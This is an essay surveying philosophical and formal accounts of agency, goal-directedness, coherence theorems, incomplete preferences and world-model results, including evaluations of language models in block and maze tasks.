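Scientists who disagree about whether a slime mould is an agent could all be right, if the answer depends on how each of them describes it. Hallgren took this idea from Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its designer intended, so we can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing how it works inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, roughly, a system is an agent if we can predict its behaviour well from the intentional stance.

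*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance, and a game-playing computer supports it much better. The paper's example of such a computer is a network from the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well by reacting to the position on the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and useful.

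This seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics, without ever needing to ask what she wanted. He argued that they would still miss a real pattern. She could place the same order by phone or by letter, and the movements of phoning and writing have little in common except that they buy the shares. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that every such pattern is agency. The average purchases of Becker's random shoppers also follow a real pattern, although none of the shoppers is trying to buy anything in particular.

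### Four properties and the choices behind them

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. Under their definition, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent must be an individual with a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Any goal will do, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require the goal of staying in existence.

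The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can go in several places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Programmers can likewise define a learning agent as a whole neural network together with its random number generator, or as only the network's last few layers. The agent's best policy can change depending on where they draw the boundary.

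To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, an observer has to choose which causes to include. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, one could call falling the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, seems to act from within. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on which reasonable set of causal variables the observer chooses.

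It is easy to invent goals that fit behaviour. For example, an observer could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have known since the late 1990s that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, just as indifference between all baskets fits any choice a shopper makes. The observer needs some extra principle to rule out such goals. She might prefer simple goals or, following Dennett, goals that help her predict behaviour.

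Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation. A policy that gives an action for each observation adapts in the sense that it responds to what it observes, but it can also be considered a fixed rule, because it always gives the same action for the same observation.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof for later work. They argue convincingly that an observer has to make these choices. But calling the choices arbitrary goes too far, because how well a frame predicts isn't up to the observer. For example, if a thermostat has jammed with the heater on, an observer who thinks it is trying to keep the room at 20°C will wrongly expect the heater to go off on a hot day.

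### Boundaries in the map and in the world

One commenter on Wyeth's post made a similar argument about the boundary alone. The commenter wrote that people are confused about agency because they are confused about what it means to be a separate thing that can act. On this view, separation comes from how we frame our observations and is not a feature of the world itself, so anyone who looks for agents that exist independently of a description will get confused.

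Another commenter objected that this argument would imply that there are no differences between things at all. Many strong bonds hold the molecules of a chair together, and few connect the chair to the floor. Similarly, far more information flows within each commenter's brain than between the two brains through the comments. A separation can therefore be partial or gradual without being just a modelling choice.

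The first commenter replied that even a claim about bonds comes from somebody's model of the world. They accepted that modelling things as separate leads to better predictions, and that saying there is no evidence of physical separation was perhaps too strong. But in their view, nobody can check whether separation exists apart from every model.

That may be true, but it applies equally to chairs, planets and molecules, and it doesn't leave chemists confused about molecules. The second commenter has the better argument about boundaries. Measuring connections still requires choosing which kind to count, since chemical bonds would separate a company's employees, while the flow of orders and invoices would group them together. Dense internal connections are also not enough to make something an agent, since rocks have them too.

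### Relative concepts and incoherent ones

A concept can depend on a frame of reference without being incoherent. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h, her velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and physicists don't ask which is her real velocity. The concept would be incoherent only if people using the same frame and the same measurements could get conflicting answers.

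Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert a passenger's velocity from one frame to the other, and the difference in velocity between two passengers is the same in both frames. Nobody has a rule like this for agency. The length of the shortest program for some data is an intermediate case, because changing the machine changes it by at most a constant. Agency therefore seems relative rather than incoherent, but nobody yet knows how much it can change between frames. One way to find out is to apply several exact tests to the same system.

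### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. The device explanation lists how the system responds to each situation. The agent explanation gives it a goal and supposes that it takes the best action for that goal, apart from mistakes at some unknown rate. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so the observer averages over all the response rules, or over all the goals and error rates. She starts with a probability of one half for each explanation and applies Bayes' rule:

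P(agent, given behaviour) = P(behaviour, if agent) / [P(behaviour, if agent) + P(behaviour, if device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules. Described as an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons.

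When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach and even a poor route was unlikely to be an accident. When the triangle moved randomly, neither explanation fitted well, but the device explanation was 92% likely.

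In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to a different one. An observer who assumed a single goal throughout would conclude that the triangle was a device, while one who allowed for changes of goal would be almost certain that it was an agent. Both observers would see the same movements, so their conclusions would differ only because of their hypotheses.

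The thermostat is hard to classify as a device or an agent, because "heat the room when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues' formulas give a way to compare the two explanations. Suppose an observer sees a thermostat in a cold room ten times and in a warm room ten times, and it switches the heater correctly every time. Under the device explanation, the thermostat has one unknown probability of responding correctly to cold and another for warmth. If every value of these probabilities is equally likely beforehand, ten correct responses have a probability of 1/11 for cold and 1/11 for warmth, or 1/121 together. Under the agent explanation, the thermostat has a single unknown error rate, so twenty correct responses have a probability of 1/21.

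But the observer also has to guess the target temperature. With four candidates, only one of which fits, the probability falls to 1/84, and the thermostat is 59% likely to be an agent. With eight candidates, the figures are 1/168 and 42%. A longer record would favour the agent explanation, because it has one unknown rate and the device explanation has two.

Ideally, Orseau and colleagues would include every computable device and give shorter programs more weight, as in Solomonoff's method. But one of these devices is a program that can imitate any agent, so the agent explanation could then score higher than the device explanation by no more than a fixed amount, however long the record. They suggest also giving less weight to devices that need a lot of computing time. Everything may then start to look like an agent, because the agent explanation isn't penalized for the computing time its planning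 takes. One remedy they propose is to double the length of each goal's description when setting its weight. That looks like a correction chosen to get sensible answers, and a different correction could change whether the thermostat counts as an agent.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stop water as well as something designed for the purpose. It proposes instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its prices, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

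Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

An experimenter now changes the world in ways the mouse can learn about. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse should start choosing left. If the ice sends it the wrong way most of the time, it should choose left to end up on the right.

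The experimenter can then find out what the mouse wants by breaking the links between causes and effects. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops caring about the ice, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, but it still changes its behaviour when the cheese moves, it isn't choosing for the sake of the consequences.

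Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the goals behind them. One assumption is that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation. The test therefore looks for the shared core but isn't separate evidence that all agents have it.

To apply the test to a thermostat, one replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually doesn't. They see this as an insight, since simple agents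 often get much of their direction from whatever made them.

The answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In one common design for a learning program, an "actor" chooses actions using the predictions of reward made by a "critic". A detailed model of this program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one. The procedure can also make mistakes when its assumptions fail, such as treating a human and a robot as a single agent because they share a goal.

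*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition for AI systems. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, would exclude the thermostat for a different reason. In their view, a system has agency if it can change its own control rule while running, for example by adjusting its parameters, switching strategies or revising its goal. A thermostat with a fixed rule is autonomous because it works without outside help, but it has no agency in this sense.

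### Measuring how much a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how well a goal predicts behaviour, instead of giving a yes or no answer. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The goal being tested gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise.

For each level of success that the mouse could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond how well it does at getting cheese. They then take the level at which this policy best predicts the mouse's behaviour, and compare its predictions with random guesses:

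score = average of [ln P(action, under that policy) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for tossing a coin. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0. Doubling the utilities does not change the scores. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because such reliable avoidance is not due to chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

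A thermostat that always switches correctly scores 0.69 per decision for the goal of keeping the room near its set temperature. If it jams with the heater on, and the room is cold half the time, it scores 0 for that goal but 0.69 for making the room as hot as possible. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a range of goals for the one with the highest score.

They tested this on programs that had to cross a grid with a cliff. As they enlarged the target area, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching the target became weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the highest score over all goals stayed high, because the programs went to the nearest part of the target, so the narrower goal of reaching that part fitted them well.

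The range of goals has to exclude some trivial ones, because any policy that doesn't randomise gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes.

### The thermostat under all three tests

| Test | What it compares | Ordinary thermostat | What the observer chooses |
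|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A goal and a list of reactions | Close to even | The possible goals and reactions, and their prior weights |
| Kenton and colleagues | Behaviour before and after a change in what actions do | Not an agent alone, but an agent with its designers | The variables, and whether to include the designers |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Predictions from a goal and random guesses | 0.69 per decision, the maximum | The outcomes that a goal can be about |

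The tests agree about a thermostat that someone has disconnected from the heater. It fails Kenton and colleagues' test because nothing it does has any effect. It scores 0 for any goal about the room's temperature. Switching on and switching off are now equally good for every target, so a goal predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss. After the same twenty observations, Orseau and colleagues' method would favour the device explanation by more than 8,000 to one.

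The tests give different results for the thermostat with the cooler. Kenton and colleagues rule it out because of this experiment, but its score for the original goal stays at 0.69, because it now makes the worst choice every time. A different frame wouldn't remove this difference, because the tests measure different properties. Kenton and colleagues test whether a system responds to the consequences of its actions, while the other two tests measure whether a goal summarizes its behavior well. The behavior of the walker who obeys the card by her door fits a goal very well, but if umbrellas began to attract rain, she would keep following the card until someone rewrote it.

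### Goals in language models

Since a model's text reveals so little by this kind of measure, researchers have given language models small worlds to act in. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models fully use their abilities to reach a goal that someone gives them. A measure based on reward alone, such as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, can't answer this, because a poor result might come from a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues therefore define goal-directedness as

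GD = (actual result − result of random actions) / (best result the model's abilities allow − result of random actions)

In one task, the model is given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a typical measurement is off by about 10%. To find out how well the model could do, the researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulate the towers it would build with errors of that size. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

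Other tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height. To make one of these tasks harder, the researchers replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes added irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers couldn't be sure whether they fell short. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task, and prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The results are a poor guide to current systems. Newer models have since replaced all eight, and the researchers left out the reasoning models of the time because those models often made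 up the environment's replies.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is failing to use its abilities. Combining several skills is itself an ability, and a model without it would score badly even if it made full use of the abilities it had. Everitt and colleagues' measure and MacDermott and colleagues' are both called goal-directedness, but they can give very different scores. A model that makes full use of weak abilities scores 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure, but if its actions are almost random, it scores close to 0 on MacDermott and colleagues'.

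In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals both in a model's behaviour and inside it. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and had it move one square at a time towards a goal. They ran it ten times on each of 300 mazes and compared its moves with the shortest routes. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

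In other mazes, where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now-useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% when there was no key.

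This comes close to Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because removing the door changes what picking up the key achieves. The model mostly adapted, picking up the key in 17% of runs instead of 100%. Its internal settings were as fixed as a thermostat's, but the map it was given showed the change. However, one could also treat the door as one more thing the model observes. On that description, the model followed the same rule from maps to moves throughout and didn't adapt at all.

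Arghal and colleagues think behaviour alone isn't enough to establish goal-directedness, which they understand as beliefs, planning and choice working together. They trained probes, small programs that try to read particular information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned about its move, its activity contained less about the layout and longer plans and more about the next move. Theorists have tried to prove that capable agents must contain a model of their world, and this map is an example of one. But a probe can find information that a model never uses. To be sure that the map guides the moves, researchers would have to change the map inside the model and see whether the moves change to match.

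### Consistency and preferences

Mistakes can be scattered or systematic, and counting them doesn't distinguish the two. The model's moves varied more from run to run in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Some variation is harmless when there are several shortest routes, but the moves also departed further from the best policy, so the model became less coherent as well as less accurate. Its tendency to move toward the useless key was more systematic, and an observer could describe it as a weak preference for keys.

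Both experiments gave the model a goal, so neither can show whether it has consistent preferences of its own. Testing for those would require the economists' concept of an agent as something with a stable ranking of outcomes. A researcher could ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and look for cycles, as Houthakker did for shoppers. She would need many pairs because a model choosing at random between each pair of three outcomes would still avoid a cycle three times out of four.

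The researcher would also have to repeat each question with the options reordered or reworded. If the answers changed, the model might have inconsistent preferences, or it might be responding to a real difference between the questions. For example, a ticket offered by a friend as a gift is a different outcome from the same ticket offered as a favour to be returned. The researcher has to decide which versions of a question offer the same choice before she can count inconsistencies.

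## Whether competence requires beliefs and a utility function

Finding cycles in a model's preferences would matter more if cycles led to worse outcomes for the model. Many writers on AI safety have argued that a system with cyclic preferences, or any other departure from maximising expected utility, will sometimes end up with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had. On this view, training or competition should remove such systems, leaving only ones with beliefs and a utility function. If this is right, the shared core is more than a convenient way to describe choosers.

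### The money pump

The shopper whose choices formed a cycle chose an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple. Suppose she will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one she likes better. If she starts with a plum, she pays to swap it for a pear, then the pear for an apple, and then the apple for a plum. She has a plum again and is 3p poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

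An agent with cyclic preferences could escape a money pump by foreseeing the trader's plan and refusing the first trade, without changing her preferences. *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* (Levy, 2014) discusses long-standing objections of this kind. Even if the money-pump argument works, it rules out only cyclic preferences. A utility function also requires completeness, the axiom that the agent can compare any two options.

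In his 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley explains why completeness is a substantial assumption. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But if she can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function describes it, because the album would need the same utility as the egg with the dollar and the egg without it, and she prefers the egg with the dollar.

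Such gaps are common in ordinary life, and *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) argues for revising decision theory to allow them. Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for how people should choose.

Gaps seem to create a new money pump. Suppose she has A+ and someone offers her B for it. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she might accept. If she is then offered A for B, she might accept again. She would end up with A when she could have kept A+. But unlike the shopper with the plum, she doesn't prefer what she is offered in either swap.

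Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up A+, she may keep B but may not swap it for A. Keeping B doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A to B.

The rule can't force her to take a worse option over a better one either, if her preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can work out how she will respond to them. Suppose she gave up X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Z because it is worse than X, so she has to take Y. If Y were worse than Z, it would also be worse than X, so she would have foreseen that both options were worse than X and kept X. If she doesn't know what offers are coming, she may still lose out, but Thornley blames that on her ignorance rather than her preferences.

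### What the theorems leave out

Thornley also checked the theorems that people cite for the claim that competent agents must maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's start from axioms about preferences and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they restrict only a person's beliefs. The complete class theorem is about avoiding dominated rules, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but his arguments for the other three depend on the completeness axiom.

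Thornley is right about the theorems. Wald's statistician, for example, starts with a number for every loss, and any two numbers can be compared. Thornley's critics have a better reply about the rule. After giving up A+, the agent behaves exactly as if she preferred B to A, so they could say the rule has given her a new preference. But if she had started with B, she would be free to swap it for A. Her choice between A and B therefore depends on what she has turned down before, and a utility function over A+, A and B can't represent that.

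### A market whose choices depend on its history

Wentworth found the same dependence on history in financial markets. He told Filan that he had tried to work out what utility function markets maximise, since it is so hard to extract money from them. He then found a result he calls the "non-existence of a representative agent". In his example, traders who together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares end up with 150 of each. Depending on how they got there, they might trade Apple and Google shares at one for one or two for one.

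Wentworth didn't give a numerical example, but one needs only two traders. Suppose they own 100 units each of goods X and Y. The first always spends 80% of her wealth on X and 20% on Y, and the second spends 20% on X and 80% on Y. If the first has a share w of the total wealth, the prices that match spending to the stock of each good satisfy

price of X / price of Y = (0.2 + 0.6w) / (0.8 − 0.6w)

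With equal wealth, this ratio is 1. If the traders then bet against each other on an election, and the first wins enough to have three-quarters of the wealth, the ratio rises to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Before the bet, the traders would have refused an outsider's offer of one unit of X for 1.5 units of Y, but now they will accept it. They still own 100 units of each good between them. A utility function over their total holdings would therefore have to rank 101 units of X and 98.5 of Y both below and above 100 of each.

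The outsider still can't pump money out of this market. Each trader accepts only trades that benefit her, and the market couldn't end up with less of both goods unless at least one trader had accepted a loss. The outsider could buy X before the bet and sell it afterwards, but she would make money only if she guessed the winner.

If both traders divided their spending in the same way, the ratio wouldn't depend on who was richer. A single imaginary trader who owned everything would then accept the same offers as the market, and economists would call her its representative agent. The market in the example has no representative agent because the traders have different tastes and wealth moves between them. Wentworth takes this as a strong hint that the theory of ideal agents is wrong. The example does show that a system can resist exploitation without a utility function over what it owns, although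 each of the two traders has one.

### Agents as committees

Wentworth proposed treating any system like this as a market or committee of members who each maximise utility. A committee of two can reproduce the woman's preferences among A+, A and B. From best to worst, one member ranks them A+, A, B and the other ranks them B, A+, A. Both prefer A+ to A, but they disagree about B. If each can veto any swap, the committee will swap A for A+ and refuse every swap involving B. The members of a market also have fixed tastes, but wealthier members have more influence, so a record of who owns what supplies the missing history.

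In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau gives this picture a mathematical basis. He drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and finds that the agent's preferences are represented by a set of expected-utility functions instead of just one. The agent prefers one gamble to another when it has a higher value under every function in the set. At least one of these functions must combine an ordinary probability function with an ordinary utility function, but guaranteeing that they all do requires a stronger axiom.

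In 2023, however, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that such a committee would turn itself into a single maximiser. They credit the argument to Nate Soares, who pointed out that the members could sign contracts. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the committee starts with A or B. If it starts with A, it can swap A for B, and if it starts with B, it can swap B for A+. With vetoes it never swaps, so it ends up with A or B, each half the time. If the members agree beforehand to make both swaps, it ends up with B or A+, each half the time. Both members prefer this, because A+ has replaced A. The committee now acts as if it ranked A+ above B and B above A, which is a complete ranking. If one starting point is more likely than the other, the members can still agree to make one of the swaps only some of the time.

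In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell consider only a short-sighted agent that vetoes any trade one of its members dislikes. An agent that plans ahead can make both swaps for this coin toss and still have no preference between A and B on other occasions.

It isn't even obvious that the agent should make both swaps. If the coin gives her A, she swaps it for B, and if it gives her B, she swaps it for A+. Either way, she doesn't prefer what she gets to what she gave up. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson reject this reasoning and argue that she should compare her overall chances of each outcome with and without the swaps. They seem right, at least for an agent who can choose her plan before the toss, since both plans give her an even chance of B, and swapping gives her A+ instead of A the rest of the time.

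Petersen's 2023 post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* generalises Thornley's rule to plans and uncertain events. Petersen proves that an agent who follows the new rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even if her preferences are incomplete. He also asks whether making many choices would gradually fill the gaps in her preferences. The gaps remain if she keeps meeting the same options. Some can close in practice if options she had never considered keep appearing, but the number of options she can't compare with one another permanently limits how many gaps can close.

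A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule just moves all the completing of preferences to the first step, when the agent picks a plan. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that is both hungry and thirsty and can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay, since on another day it might have gone for the water. Choosing hay without preferring it is really different from preferring it, though the difference may be hard to observe. Someone who saw the mule make only one journey could fit a complete ranking to its behavior, and the same is true of an agent that makes one plan for its whole life.

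The difference matters in practice to Thornley, who hopes to build AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. His proposal depends on gaps in their preferences that won't close later.

### Any behaviour maximises something

All these arguments concern utility functions over a few outcomes, such as A+, A and B. If an outcome can be an entire history, the claim that competent agents maximise utility becomes trivial. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. For any policy that doesn't randomise, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy at every step, and 0 to every other history. The policy then has the highest possible expected utility, even if all it does is make a robot twitch.

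The shopper with the plum also maximises utility in this sense if she values histories in which she makes those three swaps. By that standard she hasn't lost anything. To say the trader exploited her, we have to assume she cares only about the fruit and money she ends up with. A money-pump argument therefore depends on first deciding what an agent can care about.

Tarsney (2025) makes such a decision explicitly in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, where he assumes that utility depends only on final outcomes. His agent ranks the situations it could move to by how likely they make each outcome, regardless of its past choices. Behaviour could show that a particular agent doesn't rank situations this way. An agent that followed Thornley's rule wouldn't, because whether it accepts A in exchange for B depends on whether it gave up A+ earlier.

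This still doesn't predict much about an agent with unknown goals, so Tarsney adds a probability distribution over utility functions. It treats all outcomes alike and doesn't rule out any utility function in advance. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can either settle for one of them or keep the choice between the other two. Its favourite is among those two with probability two-thirds, so it will probably keep the choice. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that most goals make power useful, though his method often can't rank an agent's options by power. He assumes for this purpose that agents maximise expected utility, but doubts that the threat of sure losses forces them to.

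### A rule for unknown chances

Reasonable people also break axioms other than completeness. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn pays £100 if it is correct. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

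No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second, where yellow wins in either bet, implies the reverse. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that the payoff for a yellow ball should make no difference because it is the same for both bets in each pair. Yet people have a good reason to choose this way, since they know that red has a probability of 1/3 and "black or yellow" a probability of 2/3, but the probability of black alone could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

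In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed how to turn this caution into a theory. Their agent has a set of probability distributions, finds each act's lowest expected utility over the set, and picks the act for which this is highest:

value of an act = minimum, over distributions P in the set, of the act's expected utility under P

If £100 has a utility of 100, a bet on red in Ellsberg's example is worth 33⅓ and a bet on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth 66⅔, and "red or yellow" is worth 33⅓, because there may be no yellow balls. The rule therefore favours red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, which are the common answers. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage derived expected utility, but they used a weaker form of independence and an axiom that favours hedging. Wyeth and Hutter's version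 of AIXI uses the same rule when it treats missing probability as ignorance.

This rule, known as maxmin expected utility, ranks every pair of acts, so the agent has no preferential gaps. An agent who, like Nau's, preferred one act to another only when all the distributions agreed couldn't compare red with black.

Maxmin agents have trouble when they learn something partway through. Suppose one of them chooses "black or yellow" and then learns that the ball isn't yellow, so she now wins only if it is black. If she updates every distribution in her set, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 and the probability of red from 1/3 to 1. Red now has the better worst case, so she would pay £1 to switch. She would then get what "red or yellow" would have given her, minus the pound, which she could have kept by choosing "red or yellow" at the start.

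She can avoid this by sticking to her original plan. She then has to act against what she would now prefer, unlike an agent who follows Thornley's rule, so defenders of expected utility can fairly call this a drawback. But it isn't a sure loss, and it doesn't make her incompetent. A capable agent can therefore have a complete ranking and a principled rule without assigning a single probability to each event.

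### A model of the world from success at many goals

Gaps and unknown chances cast doubt on arguments that derive beliefs from consistent preferences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead derives something like beliefs from success, by proving that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and some researchers use it for programs that generate video. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

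They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent's goal is a sequence of at most n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice of several such sequences. The agent doesn't randomise, and for every goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

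In the proof, the agent has to bet on its environment. Suppose the agent can now walk back after stepping right in the corridor, where that step succeeds with probability 0.8. Its goal is to try the step ten times from the middle cell and get either at most k successes or more than k. Its first action must show which of these two results it is aiming for.

When k is 7, "more than 7" is the better choice, with a probability of about 68%. When k is 8, "at most 8" is better, with a probability of about 62%. The agent therefore switches between 7 and 8, from which an observer can infer that the step succeeds about 80% of the time. Even an agent with a failure rate of 30% would have to switch at the same point, because choosing the less likely result would give it at most about 60% of the best possible chance. Repeating this for each action and each pair of states recovers the whole model.

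If P is the true probability of a transition, the theorem limits the error in the estimate:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.8 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.06 with goals of up to 101 steps, and at most about 0.02 with goals of up to 1,001 steps. A longer horizon can therefore make up for a high failure rate. Rare events are harder to estimate accurately, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be many times the true probability.

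Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that cares only about the next step needs to know less. If it wants to be in the right-hand cell immediately, it only has to know that stepping right is its best chance, not whether that chance is 80% or 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent of this kind.

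*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one half could toss a coin for every bet, so its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. For instance, an agent in the corridor might have to choose between slipping on its next try and succeeding on its next seven. The probability of a slip is 20% and the probability of seven successes is about 21%, so it should choose the successes. If it needs eight successes instead, it should choose the slip. These two choices are enough to show that the probability of a slip is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

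In his extension to agents that can't see the current state, an agent has to get only its first action right. After making its bet, it can wander at random until it has tried the step often enough, and it may reach its goal without ever noticing. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, and that it does fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes.

Richens and colleagues do not claim that an agent uses its model to plan, or that it knows what the model contains. The walker's single card by the door could be replaced by a huge box of cards, one for every goal and every history, all written by someone else. If the cards led her to success often enough, an observer could work out the probabilities from them, even if she had never thought about probabilities. The box would have to contain that information, but she might have no beliefs about it.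 Savage's theorem, by contrast, assigns beliefs to anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random.

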